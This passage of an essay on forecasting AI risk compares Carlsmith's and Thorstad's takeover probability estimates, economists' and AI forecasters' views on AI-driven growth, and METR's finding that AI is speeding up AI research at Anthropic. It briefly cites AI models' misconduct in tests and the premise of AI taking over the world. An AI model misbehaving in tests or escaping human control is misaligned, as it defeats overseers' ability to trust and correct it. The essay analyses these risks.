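unrelated estimates. With no correlation that is four, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 1.6. Nobody has measured r here. The test results are probably the least affected, because a model either submitted the code or it didn't, whatever the person reading the log believes about AI.

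A second difficulty is that the new evidence supports different links of one chain. Measurements of capability help to show that powerful systems are feasible, and misconduct in tests suggests that they are hard to make safe. Neither says much about whether people would lose control permanently. Suppose Carlsmith and Thorstad both became certain of the first three premises in Carlsmith's argument, which cover feasibility, incentives and the difficulty of alignment, and left their other numbers alone. Carlsmith's total would be

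0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25 per cent,

and Thorstad's would be

0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.15 per cent.

Thorstad's figure would have risen nearly 7,000-fold, and the two would still differ by a factor of about 170. They should probably revise the later numbers too, since a world in which alignment has proved so difficult is likely to handle accidents badly. But they cannot learn how much to revise them from tests on present systems, because no present system is strong enough to take over the world.

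### Economists and AI forecasters

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Cotra described an even wider disagreement about what AI will do to the economy. Some thoughtful people expect it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000 per cent a year or more at its peak. They have explained their reasons to one another, but their views have not converged. She thought this difference caused much of the disagreement about risk, since people who expect slow, manageable change see little reason for alarm.

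Cotra traced the disagreement over how much AI will speed up economic growth to two outside views. Mainstream economists start from the past 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2 per cent a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that period without causing a visible jump in the figures. On this view, new technology keeps growth at 2 per cent, and AI will do the same. People who expect faster change look back about 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy takes about 700 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. They reason that growth could speed up that much again once AI and robots can build more AI and robots without waiting for people.

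Both sides use history, and the answer depends on how much of it they include. Kahneman's textbook team did not have this problem of choosing a reference class. The longer record contains the only large acceleration, but the economists distrust it because its early figures are very uncertain.

Each side also has a theory of why the other goes wrong. The economists think people have always expected the latest invention to change everything, and that a story about rapid growth will leave out obstacles, because "things are just always hard and slow". The AI forecasters think their critics assume there will be a bottleneck without checking whether any particular one would limit growth to 2 per cent, or even 10. These theories make debate almost useless, because an economist will see a more detailed account of how robots could build robots as a more elaborate version of the usual mistake. Alexander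 similarly refused to be moved by a better argument about the Bronze Age. Cotra admitted that she sympathised with the people who expect faster change.

She hoped measurements would be more useful than arguments, starting with measurements of whether AI speeds up AI developers. An early METR experiment had found that it slowed programmers down. She also worried companies might see a dramatic acceleration internally and not disclose it.

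METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied some of the evidence she wanted and partly confirmed the worry. METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

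*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called this the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra had not seen the removed material, so she worked forward from the published result. If overall progress has doubled, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because computing power also contributes and its growth hasn't sped up as much. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, their work must be going four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure. Easy discoveries run out sooner at that pace, so she guessed that the speed-up was now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold. If the process feeds on itself, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

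This is sequence thinking by someone who knows its dangers, and Cotra called her figures very uncertain. They depend heavily on the share of software progress attributed to labour. The speed-up is only about three to five times if that share is two thirds instead of half, and eight to 27 times if it is one third. The staff's estimate is a weak check, since the programmers in METR's early experiment mistakenly believed that AI was making them faster.

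An economist could accept the tenfold figure and still expect growth of 2 per cent, because the obstacles they have in mind are mostly outside software. Cotra suggested testing this by finding a factory that has adopted AI heavily, perhaps one that makes solar panels, and checking whether its production has sped up.
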